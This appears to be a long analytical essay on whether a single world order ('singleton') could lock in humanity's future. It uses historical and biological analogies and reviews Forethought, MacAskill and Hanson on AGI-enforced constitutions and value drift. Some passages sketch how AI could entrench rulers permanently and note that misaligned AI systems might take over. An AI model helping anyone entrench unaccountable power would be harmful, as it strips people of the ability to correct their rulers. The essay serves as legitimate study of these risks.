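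Most of the restrictions concerned war. Macmillan's *Tokugawa Government* lists bans on moving troops outside a domain, making alliances and coining money. The shogunate also limited each domain to one castle, and its code of 1615 forbade new ones, according to EBSCO's *Promulgation of the Buke Shohatto and Kinchū Narabini Kuge Shohatto*. The same source reports that the Tokugawa reserved the right to approve the lords' marriages, because families had used marriage to form alliances during the civil wars. The code's thirteen articles covered warriors' behaviour in general, but Butler's *Laws Governing Military Households* points out that the shogunate meant to enforce only a few of them the way it would enforce a law against burglary.

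The main method of enforcement was alternate attendance. A lord had to leave his wife and children permanently in Edo, now Tokyo, and normally spent every other year there himself. The third shogun made this rotation official in 1635. A lord who planned a rebellion would have risked his family's lives. He also had less money for soldiers, since the journeys and the houses in Edo took a large part of his income, according to Kodama. The shogun could also shrink a lord's domain, move him to another one or execute him. Willamette University counts about 213 cases in the first fifty years in which lords lost all or part of their land, and 281 transfers. That is about ten a year in total, so the threat was real. Inspectors and spies also reported on the lords.

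After the shogunate put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1637–38, Japan had no major war for over two centuries. The lords still competed for rank at the shogun's court, and later for sales of their domains' products in the big cities. They supported scholars, and Kodama notes that their houses in Edo became places of research. But in 1614 the shogunate banned Christianity, which had gained some 300,000 converts, and many of the rebels at Shimabara were Christians.

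Kodama argues that alternate attendance also made Japan's domains considerably more alike, politically and culturally, because lords and their retainers from every region kept travelling to the same city. In his view, this similarity helped the next government unify the country quickly. A singleton that wanted to preserve different societies would have to be careful with such a method, since it could prevent wars between provinces but also gradually remove their differences.

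The order broke down after American warships arrived in 1853. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) argue in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* that the threat from Western powers pushed smaller states such as Japan to centralise. In 1862 the shogunate relaxed alternate attendance and let the lords' families go home, partly so that the lords could spend more on coastal defence. Within six years, an alliance led by two large domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, had overthrown it. Releasing the hostages probably made the rebellion easier, but the shogunate was already in trouble by the time it felt it had to release them.

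### Slavery and the American Civil War

The American Constitution of 1787 contains restrictions much like the shoguns'. States may not coin money or make treaties. Without the consent of Congress, they may not keep troops in peacetime or go to war unless invaded. The Supreme Court decides disputes between them. In 1839 Missouri and the territory of Iowa both called out militias over a strip of land on their border. The men went home without a battle, and ten years later the Supreme Court settled the border.

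States otherwise made most of their own laws, and in principle each decided whether to allow slavery. But the issue kept returning to the federal government for two reasons. First, enslaved people escaped. The Constitution required free states to return them, and an 1850 law made federal officials enforce this and punished anyone who helped a fugitive. Second, the country was expanding. Every new state sent two senators to Washington, so each decision about slavery in the West affected who would control the federal government. In 1820 Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one to keep the number of slave and free states equal.

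In 1854 Congress tried to make slavery a local question again by letting the settlers of Kansas decide it for themselves. Because the result would have national consequences, supporters of both sides moved there to affect it, and they were soon killing each other. In 1857 the Supreme Court tried to end the dispute by ruling that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, but many northerners refused to accept the decision as final, and the ruling made the conflict worse.

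Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without a single electoral vote from a slave state. He promised to leave slavery alone where it existed but to stop it from spreading. Seven states declared they had left the Union before he took office, and four more followed after the fighting began. By then the dispute was about the authority of the top level itself, specifically whether a state could leave and who had the right to decide. The federal army had only about 16,000 men, most of them in the West, so it could not have stopped the secession at once even if the outgoing president had ordered it. The war that followed probably killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers.

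The North's victory preserved the Union but also changed it. A constitutional amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and in 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that no state could leave on its own authority. The earlier arrangement should not be counted as a success even before it broke down, because the states had kept the peace with each other partly by agreeing not to protect enslaved people. Nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860, and the federal government helped to catch those who fled.

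### Why worker bees destroy each other's eggs

In many social insects, a queen lays most of the eggs and her daughters, the workers, do most of the work. Workers usually cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. So a worker could raise her own sons while the others gathered the food. In many species the other workers prevent this by eating her eggs or attacking her, which biologists call worker policing.

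Part of the explanation is that a worker shares different amounts of her genes with different males. She shares half with her own son. Half of her genes come from the queen, her mother, and each of these has an even chance of being in a given brother, so she shares a quarter with him. A male has only one set of chromosomes and passes on all of it, so full sisters share three quarters of their genes, while half sisters with different fathers share a quarter. A sister passes half of her genes to her son, so a worker shares three eighths of her genes with a full sister's son and one eighth with a half sister's son. The table shows the averages if each father has the same number of daughters.

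| Males that mated with the queen | Genes shared with a queen's son | Average share with another worker's son |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the queen mated with ten males, a worker passes on more of her genes through the queen's sons than through other workers' sons, and more still through her own. Evolution can therefore favour both laying eggs and destroying the eggs that other workers lay. Similarly, a state in an arms race can gain both by arming itself and by stopping its rivals from arming.

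*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts the relatedness explanation with another, that workers who lay eggs reduce the whole colony's output. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports evidence that policing evolved to make colonies more efficient, not purely because of relatedness. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes an experiment on the Florida carpenter ant that also counts against relatedness as the whole explanation. Workers leave other workers' eggs alone while the colony is small and destroy them once it is large, although relatedness stays the same. Workers in small colonies seem not to reproduce anyway, so there may be nothing to police.

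In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), the biologists Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks tested whether policing deters workers from reproducing. In nine wasp species and the honeybee, they compared how effectively workers destroyed other workers' eggs with the proportion of workers that had active ovaries, a sign that they were trying to reproduce. Where policing was more effective, fewer workers tried. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing breaks down, fewer workers laid eggs in the species whose workers were more closely related. Kinship seems to restrain workers to some extent on its own, but when a queen is present, the differences between species match how effective policing is. Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation across species cannot rule out every other cause.

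### Conflict inside organisms

The insect studies belong to a wider theory about how life became more complex. Several times in evolution, units that once reproduced separately have combined into a larger one, as when single cells formed animals or insects formed colonies. Biologists call these major evolutionary transitions. According to *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, they require mechanisms that moderate conflict within the group. If any cell in a body could multiply freely at the expense of the others, the body would soon die. A group behaves more like a single organism as its parts lose the chance to gain at each other's expense.

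Suppression is rarely complete. Cancer consists of cells that escape the body's controls, and it kills many animals. In the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris*, the queen prevents most workers from reproducing until late in the colony's life. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* describes how the *B. terrestris* queen and workers then attack each other and eat each other's eggs, and how workers sometimes kill the queen. In *B. wilmattae* itself, workers produce most of the males. A bumblebee colony can therefore survive a good deal of internal conflict, at least near the end of its life.

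The queen does not direct worker policing, and any worker may destroy an egg. As a political model, it is closer to the self-enforcing moral code on Bostrom's list of possible singletons than to a world government. Kinship also limits the comparison with politics. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* explains that a worker's sacrifice can spread her own genes by helping relatives who carry copies of them. A province that gives up its army for the common good does not benefit in this way.

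### From these orders to a singleton

The historical cases support the modest claim that courts and limits on arms can turn some violent rivalries into nonviolent ones. Japan is the best example, because its lords had fought for generations and then stopped for two centuries. The settlement of the Missouri border also supports the claim, and Germany does so less clearly. But three cases cannot establish how often this works. Each ruler also changed many things at once, so nobody can tell whether Japan would have stayed peaceful with the hostages but without the castle rules.

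Orders that lasted also get more attention than those that failed. For example, the temporary German bans on private war after 1467 are much less famous than the permanent one of 1495. Suppose a hundred rulers set up courts to replace private war, and only ten of the resulting orders last a century. Somebody who studied only those ten would find a court in every one and might conclude that courts bring stability, even though the other ninety had courts too.

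Federations, empires and insect colonies are also hard to compare with a singleton because they have outside rivals, and a singleton would not. Maximilian's stated reason for the peace of 1495 was that attacks on Christendom made law and order at home necessary, and the American states united partly because they feared European powers. Insect policing also depends on rivals. According to *The evolution of queen control over worker reproduction in the social Hymenoptera*, a mutation for policing can spread if it makes colonies sufficiently more efficient at reproducing. This efficiency matters because colonies that produce more offspring replace those that produce fewer.

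But outsiders also brought down some of these orders. Napoleon's victories ended the Holy Roman Empire, and the arrival of Western fleets helped end the shogunate. The lifespans of these orders may therefore understate how long a singleton could last.

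## Does a singleton lock in the future?

How far a singleton locks in the future depends on what it makes permanent as well as how long it lasts. A singleton could rewrite its laws every decade for a million years, or it could make irreversible decisions and then fall after a century. The answer also depends on what "lock-in" means, because writers on the long-run future define the term in several ways.

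### What counts as lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses "lock-in" for a point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) covers a narrower case: if a singleton is an AGI whose values stay the same, those values are locked in. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Riedel, Finnveden and Shulman (Forethought, 2023), defines the term more broadly. A feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. The chances are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like this one.

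Suppose an immortal queen bans a religion. Nobody can overthrow her, and although she could lift the ban tomorrow, she has never changed her mind about anything. Ord's definition gives no clear answer here, because the ban is easy for her to change and impossible for everyone else. Forethought avoids his definition because applying it requires deciding whose options count, which is especially hard if the ruler is a machine built to dislike certain changes. Riedel's 2021 definition doesn't cover the queen because she is not an AGI. Under the 2023 definition, the ban is locked in because a well-informed observer would expect it to last.

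The 2023 paper acknowledges a weakness in its definition. The definition treats a society that rashly fixed its first idea of how to live the same as one that has thought for so long that it will probably never change its mind, but would still listen to a good argument.

The philosopher William MacAskill considers this the best definition he knows, but he dislikes the word "lock-in". In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025), he points out that it suggests a state nobody can leave, whereas the cases that worry him most involve powerful people who could change course but won't. He also doesn't want to define lock-in as any state that persists, because a loose version would include too much and a strict one would miss a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust. An event can also matter for a very long time without fixing anything in particular. For example, if either the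 United States or China came to dominate the world after advanced AI arrived, its system of government might change greatly over the centuries, but the distant future might still be better or worse because of which country it was.

MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good the very distant future is likely to be. This makes lock-in a matter of degree, which suits singletons better because most would narrow some parts of the future and leave others open.

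### Four things a singleton might fix

A singleton might lock in the ground rules, the division of resources, the values the top level pursues, or who holds the top level. It could lock in any one of these without the others.

An immortal queen could hold the highest authority forever but be devout in one century and an atheist in the next. Each time she changed her mind, she might rewrite the law and redistribute the land.

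A machine might instead permanently enforce two rules, a ban on weapons of mass destruction and a requirement that governments win elections. Forethought includes both among the goals that an AI system could preserve. If the machine did nothing else, voters could still replace their rulers, abolish private property or lose interest in religion. Churches and firms could still grow and collapse over a million years, but none could change the two rules.

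An institution devoted to one religion could keep its values while everything else changed. It might choose new leaders every ten years and alter its laws or move its wealth whenever doing so helped the faith.

A world government might auction all the stars in the Galaxy once and then protect the buyers' property forever. The owners could live as they liked under officials they elected. But anyone whose ancestors had bought no stars would own none unless an owner sold or gave them one.

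In practice, making one of these permanent may help to make another permanent. An institution with permanent values has a reason to keep out leaders who do not share them, and whoever owns most of the stars may eventually control the government as well. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of a particular ruler or regime. He counts values as persistent even if they include rules for their own revision, so permanent values might still leave much undecided.

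### The argument that lock-in is possible

Forethought argues that AGI would let an institution deliberately lock in almost any of these things. In its argument, the institution must preserve its values, act on them, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it.

Writing preserves values, but only roughly. The Bible still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they think of genetic engineering. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understood its goals and could apply them to new cases. Because the mind would be digital, copies could be used to correct each other's errors. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in any year, and the institution resets every copy to the majority value at the end of the year. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 years, with five about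 once in 100,000 years, and with eleven about once in two billion years. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart. Forethought considers this step of the argument solid.

Forethought is somewhat less sure that an institution could act on the values, since this needs AI systems that share the institution's goals, which nobody yet knows how to build. But a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's AI companies. Systems of roughly human ability would be enough, and it could take its time because it could forbid others to use more capable but less reliable ones. The systems' goals would not have to match the institution's perfectly either. People who wanted to ban doomsday weapons forever might accept a machine that handled a few borderline cases differently, as long as it stopped all the serious ones. If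 even this proves too hard, Forethought thinks AI systems with goals of their own would probably take over, rather than human politics carrying on as before.

The systems must also avoid value drift, which is unplanned change in the goals of an agent or institution. Its causes in humans include hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Designers might be able to remove most of these from a machine, but it would still have to learn about the world, which might change its goals. The institution could keep unchanged copies of the original system to check the ones that had learned more. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to. Forethought knows of no credible objection to the possibility of complete stability, but has no argument that rules out every source of drift.

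Preventing disruption is the other step that Forethought considers solid. A dominant institution could deal with rebels in the ways already described, so the remaining threat is natural disasters. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, so the argument works only if the institution is much tougher than humanity is now. This seems plausible for a civilisation of machines. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks the sunlight that plants need, and machines could run for years on nuclear power or stored energy.

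"AGI and Lock-in" makes its most confident claim about stability for millions of years on Earth, which an institution could achieve by giving up economic growth and new technology. It would then rarely meet a situation that its founders had not considered. Stability for billions of years would require more change. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so the institution would have to move to other stars, where it might meet aliens. It might also face physical events that nobody has yet seen in a universe only 13 billion years old. Leaving aliens aside, the paper judges it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years. It expresses more confidence in the weaker claim that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent.

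These figures describe what would be feasible, not how likely anyone is to try it. The report allows that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could not change later.

### A constitution that machines enforce

MacAskill gives a more concrete version, in which one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and want it enforced, and gives the AGI enough control over soldiers and police, by then mostly machines, to do so. The power also keeps copies of the original AGI in several places and consults them whenever it suspects the working systems have drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

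The real Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. Whoever trained the AGI would therefore have to choose between readings of the text, and the arrangement would preserve that choice along with the words. A constitution that prescribed a state religion would lock in much more than one that only required elections.

MacAskill describes several other ways present values might persist. Rulers could stop ageing. People might alter their own minds, as a zealot might to rule out doubt. Parents or governments might choose the values of the next generation, and a dictator whose subjects had been designed never to rebel would have no need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, a society that designed its children to agree with it might never discover its mistakes, if moral progress depends partly on young people who start without their elders'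 convictions.

He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, a fall of one third would be like becoming 79 per cent sure which it will be.

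MacAskill's figure is a judgement that depends on other judgements, especially about when AGI will arrive. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper, he gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years (a period in which AI drives extremely fast progress in AI itself). Someone who expected slower progress could accept all of his mechanisms and still expect the variance to fall much less by 2100.

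### Rulers who change their minds

A singleton does not guarantee lock-in, because whoever controls it may change course. Voters might replace an elected world government every few years, and MacAskill notes that even a world dictator might later give up power or reflect seriously on what is right.

He still thinks a world dictatorship would have persistent effects. A dictator would often want to stay in power and would never have to hear an opposing view. People who fight their way to such a position are also more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. So the future would probably be worse on average, even if the dictator could still surprise everyone.

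Rulers might also reach permanent control without planning it from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years. They use those ten years to find a way to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether a singleton can lock in the future depends on how quickly its rulers' risk of losing power falls. Suppose the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the rulers had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, they would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 17 per cent chance of lasting 1.3 million, and they would eventually lose power. If the 10 per cent halved with every period, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. The risk therefore has to fall from each period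 to the next, so it isn't enough for the rulers to keep repeating the methods that worked before.

Forethought gives a reason leaders might take steps toward lock-in even if they cared only about their own lifetimes. If AGI made technology and politics move many times faster, a single human life might contain as many wars and changes of power as several centuries do now. Leaders who wanted to survive would need much more stable institutions. Once they had built those, extending the stability by another thousand years might take little more effort.

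### Lock-in without a singleton

Lock-in could also happen without a singleton. Many independent powers could keep their territory indefinitely if holding it were much easier than taking it, a condition called defence dominance. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. But if defenders still had the advantage once nothing important was left to invent, they might keep it for good.

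Lock-in could matter most in space. If nobody can capture a defended star system, its first owners can keep it for as long as they like, so the initial division of the stars would shape the whole future. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever had the best ships at the time, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks the race to claim star systems could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

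States might also bind themselves by treaty. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, suggests that the great powers might divide the Galaxy and promise never to enter each other's territory. An ordinary promise would last only while each side wanted to keep it. MacAskill describes a stronger version, in which two countries build all their military and police AIs to obey the treaty and let each other check that they have. This version depends on AI science good enough to show what a system's goals are.

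Such a treaty can come close to creating a singleton. If the machines could overrule both governments on every major question, the two countries would have set up a common authority. If the machines enforced only a border and left each government in charge of everything else, the world would still be multipolar, but the border might be permanent.

Space settlement could lock in the absence of a singleton. If independent groups set off in different directions, they may soon be too far apart for anyone to coordinate them again. Forethought gives this as an example of lock-in. A singleton that stopped ships from leaving would keep the choice open longer. Competition among many powers could also narrow the future, if it favoured the same kinds of society everywhere.

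### Does a small yearly chance make lock-in certain?

One argument suggests that some kind of lock-in is only a matter of time. If a society has the same chance p each year of entering a state that it never leaves, the chance that it has done so within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t

If p is 0.1 per cent, the cumulative probability is about 10 per cent after a century, 63 per cent after 1,000 years and 99.995 per cent after 10,000 years. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that avoids lock-in has to keep avoiding it, whereas a few years under people who want lock-in might be enough to make it permanent.

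The result depends on the yearly chance of lock-in staying the same. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the total chance would never exceed about 18 per cent. The past gives some evidence that the yearly chance can vary. If it had been 0.1 per cent ever since the first states appeared some 5,000 years ago, the world would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding lock-in until now. The yearly chance was presumably far lower in the past, because no ruler had the necessary technology. It might rise sharply with AGI and then fall again if people learned to prevent lock-in.

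Forethought replies that if the stable states that once seemed fairly likely become permanently very unlikely, the world has already stabilised in at least a minimal way. For instance, a constitution that reliably stopped anyone from seizing permanent power would have made openness itself permanent. This reply preserves the conclusion that something will be locked in, but makes it much weaker, because life in a world that is permanently free to change has little in common with life in one permanently ruled by a dictator.

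The argument also gives no reason to expect that the lasting state will be a singleton. Human extinction is stable too, and so are a thousand scattered settlements that can never unite.

### Why every past empire has fallen

No empire has lasted for ever, but Forethought and Karnofsky both argue that a singleton might, because the usual causes of collapse could disappear. The table lists five of these causes.

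| Cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | A world with no foreign powers |
| Influence from abroad | Japan had almost given up guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853 | A world with no foreign societies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders in China and the Soviet Union changed their predecessors' policies | Much longer lives, or AI systems that do not age |
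| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Reaching the point where all major inventions have been made |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AI forces and an overwhelming advantage in strength |

Karnofsky adds that many modern governments do not want to keep everything as it is, since their voters expect life to improve. If technology eventually left little to improve, more governments might prefer to prevent further change.

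It is hard to know how much each cause matters. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) thought the great technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession. But according to Forethought, Anders Sandberg found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. They may both be right, because most dictators lose power in some other way before they grow old, while Stalin and Mao, who interested Caplan, had already survived the other threats to their rule.

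Removing foreign enemies may not be enough to keep a singleton in power. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* describes a computer model of farming societies in which a state's population grows until its elite has too few positions for all its members, and the state then collapses. The first states last about 500 years, but later ones last only about 200 because they start with larger populations. Around 30 per cent of states collapse in this way, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The very largest states have few neighbours able to conquer them, but they do not last especially long because all of them eventually collapse from within.

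A singleton would have no neighbours to invade it, but this result suggests that this alone would not make it safe. However, the model assumes that every state develops an internal crisis, and its states depend on farmers and a human elite. A singleton that relied on loyal AIs might avoid the crisis, but one with human officials might not, particularly if ambitious people could no longer pursue careers in rival states as they can today.

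The table also leaves out causes that nobody has seen yet. It draws only on states that had rivals and mortal rulers, and Forethought says that its list is not exhaustive. A world order that removed every familiar cause might last much longer than any empire, or it might fail in some new way. Past collapses are therefore weak evidence that lock-in is impossible, but even if their causes could be removed, that wouldn't show that lock-in would succeed.

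### Hanson's doubts about immortality

Robin Hanson thinks people give too much weight to the fact that AI systems need not die. Hanson (2022) points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely and none has taken over the world. Firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, and their values often change. He thinks the only proposed route that might lead to a lasting takeover is for a single AI system to suddenly outgrow all the others, and he doubts this will happen.

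The point about bacteria is right, but Forethought relies on more than immortality. It assumes that an institution already dominates the world and asks whether that institution could stay in control. A large majority of the great powers might set one up by agreement, without a sudden breakthrough. Hanson's scepticism about a breakthrough is a reason to think one route to lock-in is less likely, but it doesn't affect whether the institution would be stable.

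In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson offers another reason for doubt. He fears that a world government might decay as organisms and firms tend to, even though whole ecosystems and competitive industries tend to accumulate innovations. Large computer programs, for example, decay as programmers adapt them to new machines and customers. Each change makes the parts depend on each other in more ways, which makes further changes harder, until the owners throw the program away and write a new one. Legal codes also grow more tangled, though a ruler occasionally simplifies one, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Hanson later cited *The vulnerability of aging states*, a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, as evidence that ancient states also weakened with age.

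A stored program does not change by itself, so its owners could reverse any decay by reloading the original version at any time, and Forethought's institution would do something similar. But the original would suit the world its designers wrote it for. If the population, the climate or the machines had changed since then, the institution would have to either adapt the original, which could start the decay again, or prevent further change.

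Decay might not keep the future open, either. A decaying system usually becomes rigid before it fails, so a world government might spend centuries unable to reform itself and then collapse. Hanson asks whether keeping global institutions simple, with few interdependent parts, would be enough to prevent this. A top level that enforced only a few ground rules would come closest to that simplicity, since provinces could adapt to new conditions without anyone redesigning the centre.

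Hanson also thinks a better form of government could make the danger worse. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he expects that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long. But he has proposed futarchy, in which betting markets judge which policies would best achieve agreed goals. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might be very good at stopping rivals, and might keep that goal to the end while the culture beneath it drifted and humanity comfortably dwindled to nothing.

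### Learning without changing goals

The least certain part of Forethought's argument is that an institution could keep learning without changing its goals. Suppose its goal is to protect democracy, and one citizen makes a million digital copies of her mind. She can win elections by herself if each copy has a vote, but denying them the vote would deny a million people their rights. If the founders never considered this question, either answer might apply their goal faithfully or begin to change it.

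Forethought suggests asking many copies of the original system, after giving each the facts in a different order. If they all reach the same answer, it probably does not depend on how the facts were presented. If they disagree, they can discuss the case, or the institution can choose an option that is safe even if it isn't the best. This would remove much of the random drift, but it would not correct a mistake that every copy made, such as accepting a bad argument because of a flaw in reasoning they all share.

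A very cautious institution could refuse to consider any argument that had unsettled its systems in the past. It could also halt philosophy altogether, which would keep its values stable even if they made no sense on reflection. On Earth this might work for millions of years. But an institution that wanted to outlive the Earth would have to develop new technology and cope with places its founders had never seen. So an institution that avoids drift by refusing to learn may be poorly equipped to survive for billions of years.

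Learning might also lead different institutions to the same values. Forethought considers it possible that anyone who studied ethics for long enough would reach similar conclusions, whatever they believed at the start. In that case, the early choice of values would matter much less, except in institutions that refused to study ethics.

Even perfect internal stability would not protect a singleton from aliens. Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to face competition from others in roughly a billion years, and concludes that nobody is talking about "forever". This is a fair objection to the word, but Forethought counts a period of millions of years as lock-in if it greatly affects how valuable the future is. If defenders had the advantage over attackers when civilisations met, each could keep its own territory and whatever it had locked in there. Forethought also cites a prediction that,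 about 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach of any traveller. An institution that controlled all of them by then would never meet an outsider again.

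## Does conflict below keep the future open?

A singleton has no outside societies to learn from, but it can learn from the societies inside it if it lets them differ. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain an internal ecology of societies for this purpose. Suppose one province raises its children in large communal homes while its neighbours raise theirs in families. After forty years, people can compare how the children turned out. If the whole world had adopted communal homes at once, parents who suspected a problem would have had nothing to compare the homes with.

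Many societies are also more likely than one to find something new. If each of twenty independent provinces has a 5 per cent chance per century of discovering a much better way to live, the chance that at least one will do so within a century is about 64 per cent.

MacAskill applied this reasoning to moral values in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants a morally exploratory world that keeps its options open, and he counts the founding of a world government among the events that could lock values in, so he isn't recommending a singleton. But Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as adding that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should try to make the lasting values open-minded and exploratory. He distrusts the values people hold now, partly because the winners of history always approve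 of the result. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be pleased with their moral progress.

His practical proposal is charter cities, which have their own laws. There could be Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist ones, and people could learn from experience which produced the best society. Quillette's *the problem with longtermism* (2022) objects to using cities where people live as laboratories. The objection is weaker if the residents chose to come and can leave. Another difficulty is that a Marxist and an anarchist would judge the results by different standards, so they might never agree on which city was best. Such experiments are better at exposing failures than at ranking successes, because both would probably agree that a city had failed if it had a famine or half its people fled.

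A rival society can expose a failure and offer a model for reform, but someone with enough power still has to want the reform. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticises MacAskill for showing little interest in social institutions and in the part violence plays in them, including in ending them. American slavery supports this criticism. The slave states bordered free states for more than half a century, but the people who profited from slavery did not copy their neighbours, and ending slavery took a war.

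### Exploration from the centre

The provinces in these examples experiment because they want different things. A singleton might instead run the experiments itself, without independent provinces. In July 2026, AI researcher Beren Millidge considered whether this could work.

He divides the benefits of having many independent agents into two groups. The first comes from avoiding the problems of running anything very large, such as subordinates who pursue their own interests. He expects better communication and reliable AI to remove most of these problems. The second group is local knowledge and exploration, which a singleton would have to supply for itself.

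Local knowledge looks like the easier of the two problems. A planning ministry in 1930 could not have known what every shopkeeper knew about her customers. Millidge thinks a centre with much better communication and computing could collect most of this knowledge, and notes that large internet firms already plan a lot of economic activity centrally.

Exploration is harder. Big companies rarely develop new businesses as well as the open market does, because a new business may take customers from the parent's main product and the parent won't give founders the large shareholdings that motivate them elsewhere. A singleton whose parts all shared its goals would not have this conflict of interest. It could also stop teams from unknowingly repeating each other's failed experiments.

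AlphaStar, a program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, is a small precedent. A single algorithm set up a league of artificial players with different strategies and had them compete. The variety made the program stronger, even though none of the players was independent. But every player had the goal of winning at StarCraft, so competition among them could not have shown whether the game was worth playing.

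A singleton might have the same limitation. If the centre decides which experiments to stop, a blind spot in its judgement affects all of them. In the example of the twenty provinces, the 64 per cent chance would fall to zero if the centre dismissed the better way of life wherever it appeared. Millidge suggests that a sensible singleton would avoid repeating its old lines of thought, use several evaluators with different standards, and try some things it believed were bad. Random variation would eventually test even the ideas that every evaluator had rejected, though very inefficiently.

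Millidge leans towards thinking that a singleton could explore better than many independent agents do, but he leaves the question open. He adds that a singleton with many independent evaluators might begin to resemble a decentralised system, and that exploring different values might break it apart. The evaluators seem to be the weak point. If the centre can dismiss evaluators who disagree with it, they are independent only until they find something important. Preventing the centre from dismissing them would give them much the same protection as a province with guaranteed rights. To explore well, a singleton would therefore probably have to give up some control over what its parts thought and tried, even if it kept full control over weapons.

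### How fair competition can end variety

A province with guaranteed rights can still disappear without anyone attacking it. Suppose a religious community with large families makes up 1 per cent of the population and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. At the start, there is one member for every 99 other people. With continuous growth, the ratio of members to others after t years is

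(1/99) × e^(0.01t)

The community makes up 99 per cent of the population when this ratio reaches 99. This happens when e^(0.01t) equals 99 × 99, or 9,801, which takes about 920 years. The community passes 10 per cent after about 240 years and half after about 460. It can grow this way without breaking any rule, even if the top level treats every community exactly alike.

The others' share could fall even while their numbers grew. If they grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be almost 10,000 times as many of them after 920 years, which is more than any planet could feed. If the total population instead stayed at ten billion, the others would shrink from 9.9 billion to 100 million. With an advantage of only a tenth of a percentage point, the same change would take about 9,200 years, still very short compared with the millions of years a singleton might last.

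Real advantages rarely stay constant for so long, because children leave the faith and rivals copy what works. A top level that did not want to rely on this could make all communities grow at the same rate, by paying the others to have more children or by restricting the fast-growing community. It could also set a ceiling on size. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill suggesting international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market. Or the top level could tax communities more heavily as they grew, so that the advantage shrank steadily and disappeared at, say, 60 per cent of the population. The table shows the community's share of the population under each rule.

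| Rule | Share after 500 years | Share after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60% | 99.6% |
| Equal growth for everyone | 1% | 1% |
| No community above half | 50% | 50% |
| Advantage disappears at 60% | 34% | 57% |

Each rule favours a particular outcome. Equal growth preserves the shares that existed when the rule began, including any that resulted from conquest. If a community was growing because outsiders wanted to join, the top level would have to turn converts away. A ceiling requires somebody to decide what counts as one community. But leaving everyone alone also favours whichever outcome follows, since the top level could have prevented it.

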